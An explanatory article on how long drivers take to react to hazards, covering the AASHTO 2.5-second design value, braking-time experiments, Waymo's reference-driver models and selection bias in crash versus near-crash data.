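# How long humans need to override or review autonomous vehicles and AI agents

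## Where does the 2.5-second reaction time in road design come from?

American road designers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and start braking. The figure comes from *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, a manual published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) that engineers call the Green Book. Designers use the figure to calculate stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see to stop before reaching an obstacle.

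### The formula

Stopping sight distance is the sum of two distances. While reacting, the driver travels at full speed for *t* seconds. The car then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. On a level road, in American units:

SSD = 1.47*Vt* + 1.075*V*²/*a*

Here *V* is the speed in miles per hour, *t* the reaction time in seconds and *a* the deceleration in feet per second squared. The two constants convert miles per hour into feet per second.

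A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet per second, so it travels 220 feet during a 2.5-second reaction. Braking at 11.2 ft/s², the deceleration AASHTO assumes, adds 88² ÷ (2 × 11.2), or about 346 feet. The Texas Department of Transportation's design table, *Stopping Sight Distance*, lists these distances as 220.5 and 345.5 feet at 60 mph. Designers round the total of 566.0 feet up to 570.

Braking from 60 mph at that rate takes almost 8 seconds. The driver's reaction takes up about a quarter of the stopping time but nearly 40 percent of the distance, because the car has not yet begun to slow. At 30 mph the car travels farther while the driver reacts (110 feet) than while it brakes (86 feet). Each additional half-second of reaction time adds 44 feet at 60 mph. This raises construction costs for highway agencies, because a longer required sight distance means a longer, gentler curve over a hilltop.

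### The value in successive editions

*New Stopping Sight Distance Model for Use in Highway Geometric Design* (Koppa, Fambro and Fitzpatrick, 2000) dates the basic model of stopping sight distance to 1940. Engineers then knew little about how drivers behave, and the National Academies describe the early criteria of AASHTO's predecessor, AASHO, as simple rational models of presumed behaviour. Histories of the manual usually credit AASHO's 1954 policy on rural highways with setting the reaction time at 2.5 seconds for all speeds. Before that, the time decreased with speed, from 3 seconds at 30 mph to 2 seconds at 70 mph. If the 1954 date is right, the 2.5-second figure is older than all four of the studies that engineers now most often cite for it.

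Even without the 1954 date, it is clear that the 2.5-second figure came before three of those four studies. In *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*, a 1995 report for the Federal Highway Administration, Lerner and colleagues took the figure from the 1990 edition and tested it on older drivers. They say Olson and colleagues did much the same in the 1980s. Fambro, Fitzpatrick and Koppa followed in 1997. All three teams asked whether the existing number was large enough and concluded that it was. This is useful confirmation, but they did not derive the number from data.

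The reaction time stayed the same while the other inputs changed. *Highway Design and Operations Standards Affected By Driver Characteristics* (McGee, Hooper and colleagues, 1983) records that designers in the late 1940s assumed the driver's eyes were 54 inches above the road. As cars became smaller, the 1965 rural policy lowered this to 45 inches, and the draft of what became the 1984 Green Book lowered it to 42. AASHTO also replaced the coefficient of friction in the braking term with the deceleration rate used above.

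AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994) explains that the design reaction time should be longer than the average and should cover nearly all drivers under most highway conditions. It adds that 2.5 seconds was adequate for about 90 percent of the drivers in one earlier study, but would not be adequate for the most complex conditions.

The seventh edition, published in September 2018, keeps the 2.5-second figure. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) cites that edition's figure as a criterion meant to include most drivers under most conditions. An eighth edition has been in preparation since at least December 2018, when the engineering firm Kittelson (2018) reported that AASHTO was working on it.

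*Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) recommended cutting the reaction time from 2.5 to 2.2 seconds and using a slightly higher deceleration for rural and high-speed roads. This would reduce the design distance at 60 mph from 570 to 525 feet. The 2.2 seconds is the 90th percentile in crashes and near-crashes that instrumented cars recorded in everyday driving, so it depends on how representative those events are. Wood and Zhang's comparison of crashes with near-crashes is directly relevant to that question.

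### The experiments

Drivers' reaction times depend heavily on whether they expect to brake. FHWA's review of earlier research reports a median of 0.66 seconds from one of the most widely cited studies of alerted drivers, with a mean of about 0.75, a 95th percentile of about 1.2 and a range from 0.3 to 2.0 seconds. The median matches the one usually quoted from Johansson and Rumar (1971), who told 321 Swedish drivers to brake when they heard a horn somewhere on the road ahead. Because these drivers were expecting the signal, their reaction times don't directly measure how long an unprepared driver takes to understand what is happening.

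Olson and colleagues placed an object in the driver's lane where sight distance was limited, so that drivers had to react with some urgency. The 49 younger drivers reacted in an average of 1.10 seconds when the object surprised them and 0.72 seconds when they knew it was coming. The 15 older drivers were about as fast, and knowing about the object shortened their average reaction time by 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.38 seconds for the younger drivers. FHWA doubted that the similarity between age groups would generalise, because the tests took place in daylight and good visibility and the older volunteers may have been unusually alert.

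Lerner and colleagues tried harder to make the event a surprise. Drivers used their own cars and believed they were rating the quality of the road. As they drove at about 40 mph on a stretch closed to other traffic, a yellow crash barrel rolled out from behind some brush roughly 200 feet ahead and appeared to be heading into the road. Chains held it at the shoulder. Of 253 participants, 116 produced a usable trial; equipment failures, weather, stray traffic and similar problems ruined the rest. Among the 56 drivers with a measured braking time, the mean was 1.51 seconds, the median 1.44 and the 85th percentile 1.91. The slowest took 2.54 seconds, slightly longer than the 2.5-second design value.

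But only 59 of the 116 drivers braked. Another 42 steered without braking, a sensible choice when the barrel was at the side of the road, and 15 showed no visible reaction. The percentiles describe only the drivers who braked, and fewer than half of the whole group are known to have braked within 2.5 seconds. The setup also limited how slow a recorded response could be, because the car reached the barrel about 3.4 seconds after it appeared. A driver who needed 4 seconds would have passed the barrel and been counted as not braking. Experiments of this kind therefore provide little information about the slowest drivers, who are the ones a designer most needs to know about.

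The share of drivers who braked also varied, from 75 percent in the first version of the procedure, where they had been on the road for more than an hour, to 38 percent in the second, where they had driven for about ten minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference. FHWA found similar variation in other studies, where the share of drivers who responded to the brake lights of the car in front ranged from about 30 to about 80 percent.

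Fambro, Fitzpatrick and Koppa ran the largest research programme aimed specifically at the design value, published in 1997 as National Cooperative Highway Research Program Report 400. The programme consisted of four coordinated braking studies on controlled courses and open roads. Their later paper, *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, gives a mean response time of about 1.1 seconds to an unexpected object and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds. They concluded that 2.5 seconds covers most drivers.

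The table below compares these results with three roadside studies of drivers who did not know they were being watched. Savolainen and colleagues compiled the figures, which are in seconds. Their compilation has no column for drivers who never responded, so each row should be read as the distribution of times among drivers who did.

| Study | Drivers | Event | Mean | 85th percentile | 95th percentile |
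|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivak and colleagues, 1982 | 1,644 | Unexpected signal | 1.21 | 1.78 | 2.40 |
| Wortman and Matthias, 1983 | 839 | Unexpected signal | 1.30 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Chang and colleagues, 1985 | 579 | Unexpected signal | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Olson and Sivak, 1986, younger | 49 | Unexpected object | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Olson and Sivak, 1986, older | 15 | Unexpected object | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
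| Olson and Sivak, younger | 49 | Expected object | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Olson and Sivak, older | 15 | Expected object | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Lerner and colleagues, 1995 | 56 | Unexpected object | 1.51 | 1.91 | 2.20 |
| Fambro and colleagues, 1997 | 38 | Unexpected object | 0.99 | not given | not given |
| Fambro and colleagues, 1997 | 26 | Expected object | 0.59 | not given | not given |

Mean reaction times for surprised drivers fall between about 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, so the design value is roughly double a typical response. Slower drivers have little margin. In the three roadside studies, which have by far the largest samples, the 95th percentile lies between 2.35 and 2.50 seconds. Those drivers may have reacted less urgently because a signal often leaves time for a leisurely stop. Even so, the roadside results support 2.5 seconds as a value that about 95 percent of responding drivers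 meet.

### Why a high percentile, and what the value assumes

Everyone who uses a stretch of road has the same view ahead, so if engineers designed for the median reaction time, half of all drivers would need longer than the design allowed. AASHTO has long called for enough distance for a below-average operator or vehicle. McGee and colleagues quote that wording from the draft of the 1984 edition of AASHTO's text, and it remains in the 1994 edition. Engineers can meet that requirement by designing for a high percentile of reaction time.

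Some drivers who take longer than 2.5 seconds to react can still stop in time, because the formula also assumes gentle braking, and few drivers both react slowly and brake gently. Savolainen and colleagues estimated stopping distances with data from crashes and near-crashes. At a design speed of 60 mph, the average driver in those events would have needed 305 feet and the 90th-percentile driver 458 feet. About 3 percent would have needed more than the 570 feet provided. Using the 2.5-second reaction time without the rest of the formula removes the margin that the braking assumption adds.

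The first of three conditions behind the 2.5-second figure is that the driver can see the hazard. In its 1994 edition, AASHTO measures reaction time from when the driver "recognizes the existence" of the hazard. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* measure it from when the hazard becomes visible. These moments nearly coincide if the driver is watching the road, but a driver looking at a phone may recognize the hazard seconds after it becomes visible. AASHTO's definition excludes that delay from the 2.5 seconds. Darkness can also keep a driver from seeing a hazard in time. Older editions assumed an object 6 inches high, and FHWA cites critics who pointed out that at high design speeds even young drivers could not see such an object by headlight from the required distance.

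The formula also assumes that drivers simply brake, without having to choose between responses. In the barrel experiment, drivers readily swerved as well. Those who swerved more sharply braked later, after 1.70 seconds on average, compared with 1.44 seconds for those who swerved slightly or not at all.

Finally, the 2.5-second value applies to drivers who are paying attention. AASHTO describes stopping sight distance as sufficient for "reasonably competent and alert drivers" making a hurried stop under ordinary circumstances. Neuman, as summarised by FHWA, disagreed with using one value for all roads and held that reaction times could range from 1.5 to 5.0 seconds depending on driver fatigue, task complexity and highway class. The National Academies likewise caution against treating the design value as a fixed human attribute.

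Because of these conditions, the 2.5-second figure does not account for two delays that can arise when a person supervises a self-driving car. The person may be looking elsewhere when a fault appears, and once they look, they have to work out whether the car is already dealing with the problem before deciding whether to intervene.

### Decision sight distance

AASHTO recommends a separate and much longer allowance, called decision sight distance, for places where drivers must work out what to do. Examples include unusual interchanges, toll plazas, points where a lane ends, and busy areas where signs and traffic compete for attention. It gives drivers time to detect something unexpected or hard to make out, recognise what it means, choose a speed and path, and complete the manoeuvre.

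A copy of AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* in circulation by 2019 distinguishes five cases. For stops, designers use the formula above with a longer time before braking. For changes of speed, path or direction, they drop the braking term and multiply the speed by a total time that includes 3.5 to 4.5 seconds for the manoeuvre. At 60 mph the results are as follows.

| Situation | Time allowed | Distance at 60 mph |
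|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stopping sight distance | 2.5 s before braking | 570 ft |
| Stop on a rural road | 3.0 s before braking | 610 ft |
| Stop on an urban road | 9.1 s before braking | 1,150 ft |
| Change of speed, path or direction, rural | 10.2–11.2 s in total | 990 ft |
| The same, suburban | 12.1–12.9 s in total | 1,125 ft |
| The same, urban | 14.0–14.5 s in total | 1,280 ft |

In both the urban and rural stops, the driver performs the same action at the same assumed deceleration. The time allowed beforehand is three times as long in the city, and all of the extra time is for perceiving and deciding.

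The evidence for these longer times is weaker than the evidence for 2.5 seconds. The 1984 edition allowed 1.5 to 3.0 seconds for detecting and recognising a situation and 4.2 to 7.0 seconds for deciding and starting to respond, based on work by McGee and colleagues. In their road test, which FHWA describes as a small validation study, drivers followed a route with eight awkward sites. They pressed a disconnected horn when they noticed each one, explained what they had seen and then changed lane or speed. Detection and recognition took 5.7 seconds on average, with a range of 1.8 to 15.1 seconds at individual sites. The decision took another 4.8 seconds on average, with a range of 2.7 to 13.7. The researchers warned against accepting some of the longer values.

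Lerner and colleagues had drivers follow a 35-mile route with 13 places where they had to change lanes to continue straight. They timed each driver from when the cue became visible to when the driver said aloud that a lane change was needed. Older drivers generally took longer, but the 85th percentile in every age group was well below AASHTO's assumption. The assumed time may therefore be longer than drivers need to notice that a lane is about to end, at least when they know they have a route to follow.

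McGee reviewed the response to the 1984 criteria and found that the states had not adopted them, because nobody had justified the cost of building roads with the longer distances.

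## Do people have a fixed reaction time?

A driver who fully expects to brake takes about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to do so, according to a much-cited 2000 review by the psychologist Marc Green. Green estimated about 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for surprises, such as an object suddenly moving into the driver's path. He concluded that expectation matters more than other influences, including age, mental workload and urgency.

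These values suit people who need a single number. In *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, Green describes how accident reconstructionists often use 1.5 seconds because they read it in a book, learned it in a class or believe it is the accepted value. Their choice can affect who is blamed for a crash.

The traffic psychologist Heikki Summala objected in 2000 that Green's values gave too little weight to urgency. In on-road studies, unalerted drivers who were about four seconds from hitting an obstacle braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, sooner than Green's figure for surprises. Drivers who were already close to the stop line when a traffic light turned yellow had a median response time below 1.0 second, compared with Green's 1.25.

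Wang (2016) cites a review in which reaction times range from 0.5 to 10 seconds for various tasks, and names urgency as a key variable. Green has since rejected the idea of a constant reaction time. In *Why Perception-Response Time (PRT) Is Not Like Gravity*, he acknowledges that he had unintentionally encouraged people to treat reaction time like gravity, which varies so little on Earth that one value will do for most purposes.

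### Braking in real emergencies

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) were the first to test Summala's objection on a large set of real emergencies. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, they analysed recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver was closing on the vehicle ahead. Most of the recordings came from SHRP 2, an American research programme that put instruments in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Another 100 came from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa, which included trucks and buses.

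The researchers measured urgency by looming, the growth of the other vehicle's image on the driver's retina as the gap closes. They divided the rate at which the image widens by its current width:

τ⁻¹ = θ̇ / θ

Here θ is the angle that the vehicle takes up in the driver's view, and θ̇ is how fast that angle changes. At a steady closing speed, θ̇/θ is roughly one divided by the time left before a collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means a collision is about five seconds away.

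Drivers behaved differently depending on whether looming had reached that value by the time they looked back at the road. In 142 events, it had already reached 0.2. All but one of these drivers started braking within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average, and car drivers reacted faster when the situation was more urgent. Some may have noticed the looming out of the corner of their eye and begun to move before they looked up, so 0.42 seconds could understate the full delay.

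In the other 122 events, the driver was watching the road while the threat grew. Two-thirds of these drivers braked within a second after looming reached 0.2, while 16 percent braked earlier and 18 percent later. But when measured from their last glance away from the road, their reaction times ranged from about one second to six, the longest the method could record.

Brake lights explain little of this. They were on throughout 59 percent of the events and off throughout another 7 percent. In the remaining third, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after. Markkula and colleagues conclude that a slow recorded reaction to the brake lights is usually a fairly quick reaction to looming that builds up later, so the recorded time is mostly the time the danger takes to develop.

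The pattern from the road recordings was checked against four simulator experiments in which a car braked unexpectedly in front of an attentive driver. The average reaction time ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds, depending on speed, gap and how hard the car braked, and the pattern explained 73 percent of that variation. The check is useful because simulator studies don't select for crashes and near-crashes, and that selection can distort reaction times in road recordings.

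### When the clock starts

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed this idea into a general method. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) defines response time relative to what the driver expects to happen.

In one example, a car approaches a junction from a side road. It should give way, but it keeps going at a constant speed and pulls out. A driver on the main road can see the car for several seconds, and it never does anything abrupt, so there is no flash or sound from which to start timing the driver's reaction.

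In this framework, reaction time is measured from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectation. If the driver expects a car on a side road to give way, that evidence appears when the car can no longer brake comfortably to a stop. A brake light on the vehicle ahead counts as surprising on a clear motorway, but not on the approach to a red signal, where the driver already expects the vehicle to slow. In that case, timing starts only if the vehicle slows in a way the driver did not expect.

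Surprise has to build up before the driver acts. Engström and colleagues give a version of the process in mathematical form:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *s*(*t*) + *λA*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

*A* is the strength of the driver's belief that a conflict is under way, and *s* is the surprise at each moment. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the driver would have given to what actually happened, so a very unlikely event adds a lot to *A* at once. The constant *k* sets how strongly surprise counts, *λA* makes old evidence fade, and *v* adds random variation. The driver brakes or swerves when *A* reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes responses faster but causes more needless braking.

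If the vehicle ahead brakes hard at close range, surprise grows quickly and the driver soon reaches the threshold. If it brakes gently and far away, each moment adds only a little evidence. Drivers therefore take longer to respond when a conflict develops more slowly.

SHRP 2 does not record the exact positions of other vehicles, so the researchers used a simpler model for real events. Annotators watched each video and marked the first surprising evidence, then the moment when the evidence became conclusive. For rear-end conflicts, they placed this second moment where the image of the vehicle ahead was widening by 0.05 radians per second. The interval between the two moments is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to the data gives, in seconds:

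response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds when the evidence arrives all at once, 1.10 seconds when it ramps up over one second, and 1.57 seconds when it ramps up over two. Green's 1.25 seconds matches the prediction for a ramp-up of about 1.3 seconds, but it is too long for faster conflicts and too short for slower ones.

The line is based on 36 events. SHRP 2 contained 119 rear-end crashes and 3,669 near-crashes in which the participant's car was the striking vehicle, but because annotation is slow, the researchers reviewed only 60 from a random selection. They then excluded events in which the driver had looked away, was drowsy or never responded, and a few that had technical problems. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in response time. The model leaves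 out age, fatigue and darkness, and the annotators had to judge what each driver would have found surprising. The researchers chose the 0.05 cut-off partly because it improved the fit, so the relationship may be somewhat weaker in new data.

They tested the line on averages from four simulator experiments, largely the same evidence that Markkula and colleagues had used. The table lists times in seconds and braking as a fraction of the acceleration due to gravity.

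| Gap when the vehicle ahead braked | Its braking | Drivers | Ramp-up time | Observed average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.60 g | 10 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 g | 20 | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 g | 48 | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.55 g | 8 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |

The predictions explain 62 percent of the variation between the four averages, which is reasonable given that three of the experiments had longer ramp-up times than any event used to fit the line. But there are only four data points, and the prediction for the longest gap is 0.8 seconds too short. A fixed value of 1.25 seconds would be 1.9 seconds too short for the same gap.

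The average of 3.16 seconds in the last row is longer than the 2.5 seconds that AASHTO allows for nearly all drivers. Those eight drivers were not necessarily slow. The vehicle ahead was far enough away when it began to brake that they had little reason to brake hard.

### How fast people can respond, and how fast they do

An observed response time shows only that the driver could respond at least that fast. Someone who brakes after three seconds might have braked after one if the situation had required it. Average response times from unhurried events are therefore a poor measure of how fast drivers can respond.

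Figures for urgent events suggest that a driver who is looking at the road can start braking in well under a second once the need is obvious. Drivers who looked up to find a collision developing braked after 0.42 seconds on average. The Waymo model gives 0.63 seconds when the evidence arrives at once, and the alerted drivers in FHWA's review had a median of 0.66 seconds. The three times are measured from different moments, so their closeness is partly luck.

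Only some slower drivers are choosing to wait. A driver who sees a toll booth in the distance, for example, has no reason to brake yet. Engström and colleagues argue that response time has no clear meaning in such cases because nothing calls for an immediate response. In a developing conflict, however, a slower driver may not yet have recognised the danger.

Eyesight tests help to separate these explanations. People who are expecting an object to loom can detect an expansion of about 0.003 radians per second. In the emergencies that Markkula and colleagues studied, drivers tended to respond only once the rate reached about 0.02, nearly seven times as much. Drivers also brake at lower levels of looming in routine traffic than they did in these emergencies. The drivers in the emergencies could probably have seen the threat sooner, but they had no reason to expect one. Videos of those who braked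 especially late often showed misleading cues, such as a vehicle that signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in its lane, though the researchers describe this observation as anecdotal.

A tighter deadline can speed up someone who is waiting because there is time to spare, but someone who is still unsure whether anything is wrong can respond sooner only by acting on weaker evidence, which means more false alarms. Override latency, the time from when a problem could first be noticed to when the human's intervention takes effect, includes that period of uncertainty, while the fastest braking times mostly exclude it.

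### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo's response-time benchmark, NIEON, predicts when a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict would begin to brake or swerve. Engineers can use the prediction to judge whether an automated car responds at least as quickly, or to set a limit on how long its computers may take. UN rules on automated lane keeping already include a broadly similar reference driver.

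NIEON covers only the timing of the response. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026; preprint 2025) presents a newer model that also covers which manoeuvre the driver chooses and how it unfolds. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

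The simulated driver estimates the other vehicle's motion from looming, which it cannot detect below a set level. It then predicts several possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. Surprise builds up if the current plan looks likely to end badly. When surprise reaches a threshold, the simulated driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best, penalizing collisions, harsh braking or steering, leaving the lane and losing speed.

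In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plan, and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. In a more urgent run, at 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, detection took about 0.2 seconds. Average braking times across 896 simulations followed the trend in published experiments, although they levelled off at about one second for the shortest gaps, where there is little human data for comparison.

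In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car veered into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond after the car began to veer. Most avoided a crash when the angle was steep or shallow, but most crashed when it was in between. Urgency alone cannot explain this difference, because the time to collision when the car began to veer was the same at all three angles. The researchers attribute the difference to uncertainty about where the car would go, which left no clear escape route. People may need extra time because they can't tell which response is safe.

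Schumann and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simulated driver, which crashed in 82.3 percent of the intermediate cases, and in 51.6 percent when they let it consider ten times as many plans. But they had adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in the rear-end and oncoming-car scenarios, so agreement there is weak evidence that it works elsewhere. Even then, it steered at least half a second later than people typically did when the angle was shallow. They then applied the same settings to a Canadian experiment in which a car turns right on red into the participant's path. This was a fairer test because they had not used that data for tuning. In one run they describe, the simulated driver takes 2.8 seconds to change plan after the other car starts to move from the stop line.

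In June 2026 Waymo announced that it uses this model, which it built and calls ReD (Reference Driver), to assess how well its own vehicles avoid crashes. Waymo argues that the industry needs a shared, scientifically grounded benchmark for what a careful and competent driver would do, and compares ReD to the crash dummies that manufacturers use to test a car's structure. ReD runs without human annotators, so engineers could apply it to thousands of scenarios. Waymo says it is working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, to build agreement on how to use such models.

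These are sensible reasons for having a benchmark, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. A slower or clumsier reference driver makes the company's cars look better, and the result depends on settings its own researchers helped choose. Peer review and the release of the research code provide some protection. The code's licence covers only non-commercial uses such as research and teaching, but outside researchers can use it to check how the settings affect the model's crash rate. They would still have to decide whether a model tuned to match ordinary simulator participants, including many of their crashes, represents a careful and competent driver.

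## How does crash data distort reaction-time estimates?

A crash happens when a driver takes longer to respond than the time available, which runs from when the driver could first notice the hazard to the last moment when braking or steering would still prevent a collision. Crash data therefore overrepresents slow responses and conflicts that gave drivers little warning, and its average response time is higher than the average for drivers in general.

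Crash data creates a selection effect because an event's chance of being included depends on the reaction time researchers want to measure. Recordings of everyday driving usually also include near-crashes, in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a collision. Adding them changes the size of the error and sometimes its direction.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 300 drivers who each face a conflict, 180 respond after 1 second, 90 after 2 and 30 after 3, for an average of 1.5 seconds. Within each of these three groups, a third of the drivers have 1.5 seconds available to respond, a third have 2.5 and a third have 3.5.

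| Response time | 1.5 s available | 2.5 s available | 3.5 s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 60 escape, 0.5 s to spare | 60 escape, 1.5 s to spare | 60 escape, 2.5 s to spare |
| 2 s | 30 crash | 30 escape, 0.5 s to spare | 30 escape, 1.5 s to spare |
| 3 s | 10 crash | 10 crash | 10 escape, 0.5 s to spare |

Fifty drivers crash, and their average response time is 2.4 seconds. The slowest drivers make up 10 percent of the whole group but 40 percent of the crashes. Drivers who crash also have less time to respond, an average of 1.7 seconds compared with 2.5 for the whole group.

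A researcher who collected different events from the same 300 drivers would get a different answer.

| Events in the file | Number | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 50 | 2.4 s |
| Escapes with under 1 s to spare | 100 | 1.5 s |
| Crashes and those narrow escapes together | 150 | 1.8 s |
| All avoided events | 250 | 1.32 s |
| Everyone | 300 | 1.5 s |

Near-crashes give the correct average reaction time only by chance. Suppose that half of conflicts allowed drivers 1.5 seconds to react, a third allowed 2.5 and a sixth allowed 3.5. The average reaction time in near-crashes would fall to 1.32 seconds. If those proportions were reversed, it would rise to 1.8. The drivers are equally quick in both cases, so researchers can't tell whether near-crash data overstate or understate reaction times without knowing how much time conflicts usually allow.

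Selection also makes drivers who crashed seem to respond faster when they had less time, even though available time doesn't affect reaction time in this example. Those who crashed with 1.5 seconds available took 2.25 seconds on average, while those with 2.5 seconds available took 3. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. When two things both affect whether an event enters the data, they become associated within the data even if they are unrelated outside it.

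*Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) describes the same problem in research on alcohol and cannabis. Researchers often compare drivers who caused a crash to those who were only involved in one, and treat the second group as a random sample of people on the road. But whether a crash is recorded depends on its severity, and the paper uses simulations to estimate the resulting bias. Crash records alone therefore cannot show that urgency makes drivers react faster, and the simulator experiments described earlier are better evidence.

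### Wood and Zhang's comparison

*Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* (Wood and Zhang, 2021) compares drivers who crashed with drivers who narrowly escaped, using data from SHRP 2, a programme that recorded American volunteers' everyday driving. Of the 4,236 crash and near-crash events available, 2,971 had both a response time and a braking rate, and about 15 percent of these were crashes. Response time, measured from the start of the event to the start of braking, averaged 1.66 seconds.

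Wood and Zhang used an algorithm to pair each crash with a near-crash under similar conditions. Before matching, the two groups differed by more than 35 percent of a standard deviation on most of the characteristics they checked, including speed, the gap ahead, traffic, light, age, sex and distraction. After matching, every difference was below 10 percent of a standard deviation, a common threshold for treating groups as equivalent.

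Drivers who crashed took 0.487 seconds longer to respond, on average, than drivers in the matched near-crashes. The standard error works out to about 0.11 seconds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drivers who crashed also braked less hard, by 0.018 g, but this difference was barely statistically significant. Wood and Zhang point out that it may exist only because a collision cuts the braking short.

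They then asked how strong a hidden difference between the paired events would have to be to undermine these results. For response time, it would have to multiply the odds that a given event in the pair was the crash by 1.6, so they call that result moderately robust. For braking, a factor of 1.1 would be enough.

### Can a crash be a "treatment"?

The matching method comes from research on the effects of treatments, such as drugs, where researchers measure the outcome after the treatment. Wood and Zhang used the crash as the treatment and response time as the outcome, although the response comes first. A crash cannot slow down a response that has already happened, so its causal effect on response time is zero. The 0.487-second difference between the two groups of drivers is real, but it exists at least partly because slow responses cause crashes.

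The method also assumes that, among events with similar recorded characteristics, crashing is unrelated to the response times that the researchers are comparing. A slow response makes a crash more likely, which violates this assumption. The sensitivity test doesn't address this problem, because it deals with hidden factors that the researchers failed to match on, not with the effect of response time on crashing.

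Matching crashes more closely with narrow escapes would not solve the problem. In the worked example, drivers who crash respond 0.9 seconds more slowly than those who narrowly escape. If a researcher paired each crash with a narrow escape that had the same time available, the gap would grow to 1.2 seconds, because only response time would then determine who crashed.

Wood and Zhang's gap between crashes and near-crashes also widened a little, to 0.487 seconds. Their earlier, longer report of the same title (2017) gives unmatched average response times of 2.03 seconds for crashes and 1.60 for near-crashes, a difference of 0.43. A change that small could have other causes. The 2017 report also includes a causal diagram, fitted to the combined data, in which response time influences whether a crash happens. That direction is more plausible than the reverse, and it means the 0.487 seconds describes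 who crashes and doesn't directly show how much time a designer should allow.

### The revised design distances

Wood and Zhang nevertheless used the difference to calculate new stopping sight distances. They first estimated the 90th-percentile response time in near-crashes, which fell as speed rose:

response time = exp(1.145 − 0.0039*V*)

Here *V* is the speed in miles per hour. They could not fit a similar model to the crashes because no characteristic predicted the 90th percentile. Instead, they added 0.487 seconds to the near-crash response time and subtracted 0.018 g from the near-crash braking rate. At 60 mph, this lengthens the response time from 2.49 to 2.98 seconds. The table compares the resulting distances with those from near-crashes alone, which appear in the 2017 report.

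| Design speed | AASHTO distance | From near-crashes alone | With the crash adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 115 ft | 121 ft | 137 ft |
| 40 mph | 305 ft | 307 ft | 343 ft |
| 60 mph | 570 ft | 572 ft | 634 ft |
| 80 mph | 910 ft | 933 ft | 1,031 ft |

At speeds from 10 to 80 mph, the adjusted distances are between 10.5 and 120.7 feet longer than AASHTO's. Another version adds a further 8.5 feet for the distance between the driver's eyes and the front of the car.

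The near-crash distances are almost the same as the existing ones at 40 and 60 mph, so the adjustment accounts for nearly all of the increase at those speeds. The adjustment is hard to justify because adding an average difference to a 90th percentile assumes that crashing drivers are slower by the same amount at every percentile. It also treats them as a separate population, when they are mostly the slow end of the population designers already plan for. In the worked example, 2 seconds is enough for 90 percent of all drivers, but covering 90 percent of those who crash would take 3 seconds.

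Wood and Zhang say their values could inform future guidance but "do not indicate issues with current SSD guidelines", because the existing formula is already very conservative. They warn that building for the longer distances may cost too much. They list the small number of crashes, the age of the data and the lack of random sampling as limitations, and recommend repeating the analysis with data from other countries and from cars with automatic emergency braking.

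### Drivers who never brake

In the 2017 report, about 69 percent of the crashes dropped out during processing, compared with 6 percent of the near-crashes. The original 4,236 events consisted of 1,455 crashes, 2,710 near-crashes and 71 other conflicts. The table of response times covers only 455 crashes, but 2,556 near-crashes. These add up to 3,011 events, slightly more than the 2,971 in the main analysis.

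Wood and Zhang removed events with missing or invalid response times or braking rates. A driver who hits something without braking has no braking time, so this probably removed many of the least responsive drivers. Two analyses of the 100-Car study, a smaller forerunner of SHRP 2 in the Washington, D.C. area, suggest that such drivers are common in crashes.

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that drivers made no evasive response in 23 of 68 crashes, compared with 37 of 760 near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, 9 of the 14 drivers who crashed did not respond, while all 377 who had a near-crash did. *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance* (McLaughlin, 2007) found no braking before impact in 10 of the 13 rear-end crashes it examined from the same study.

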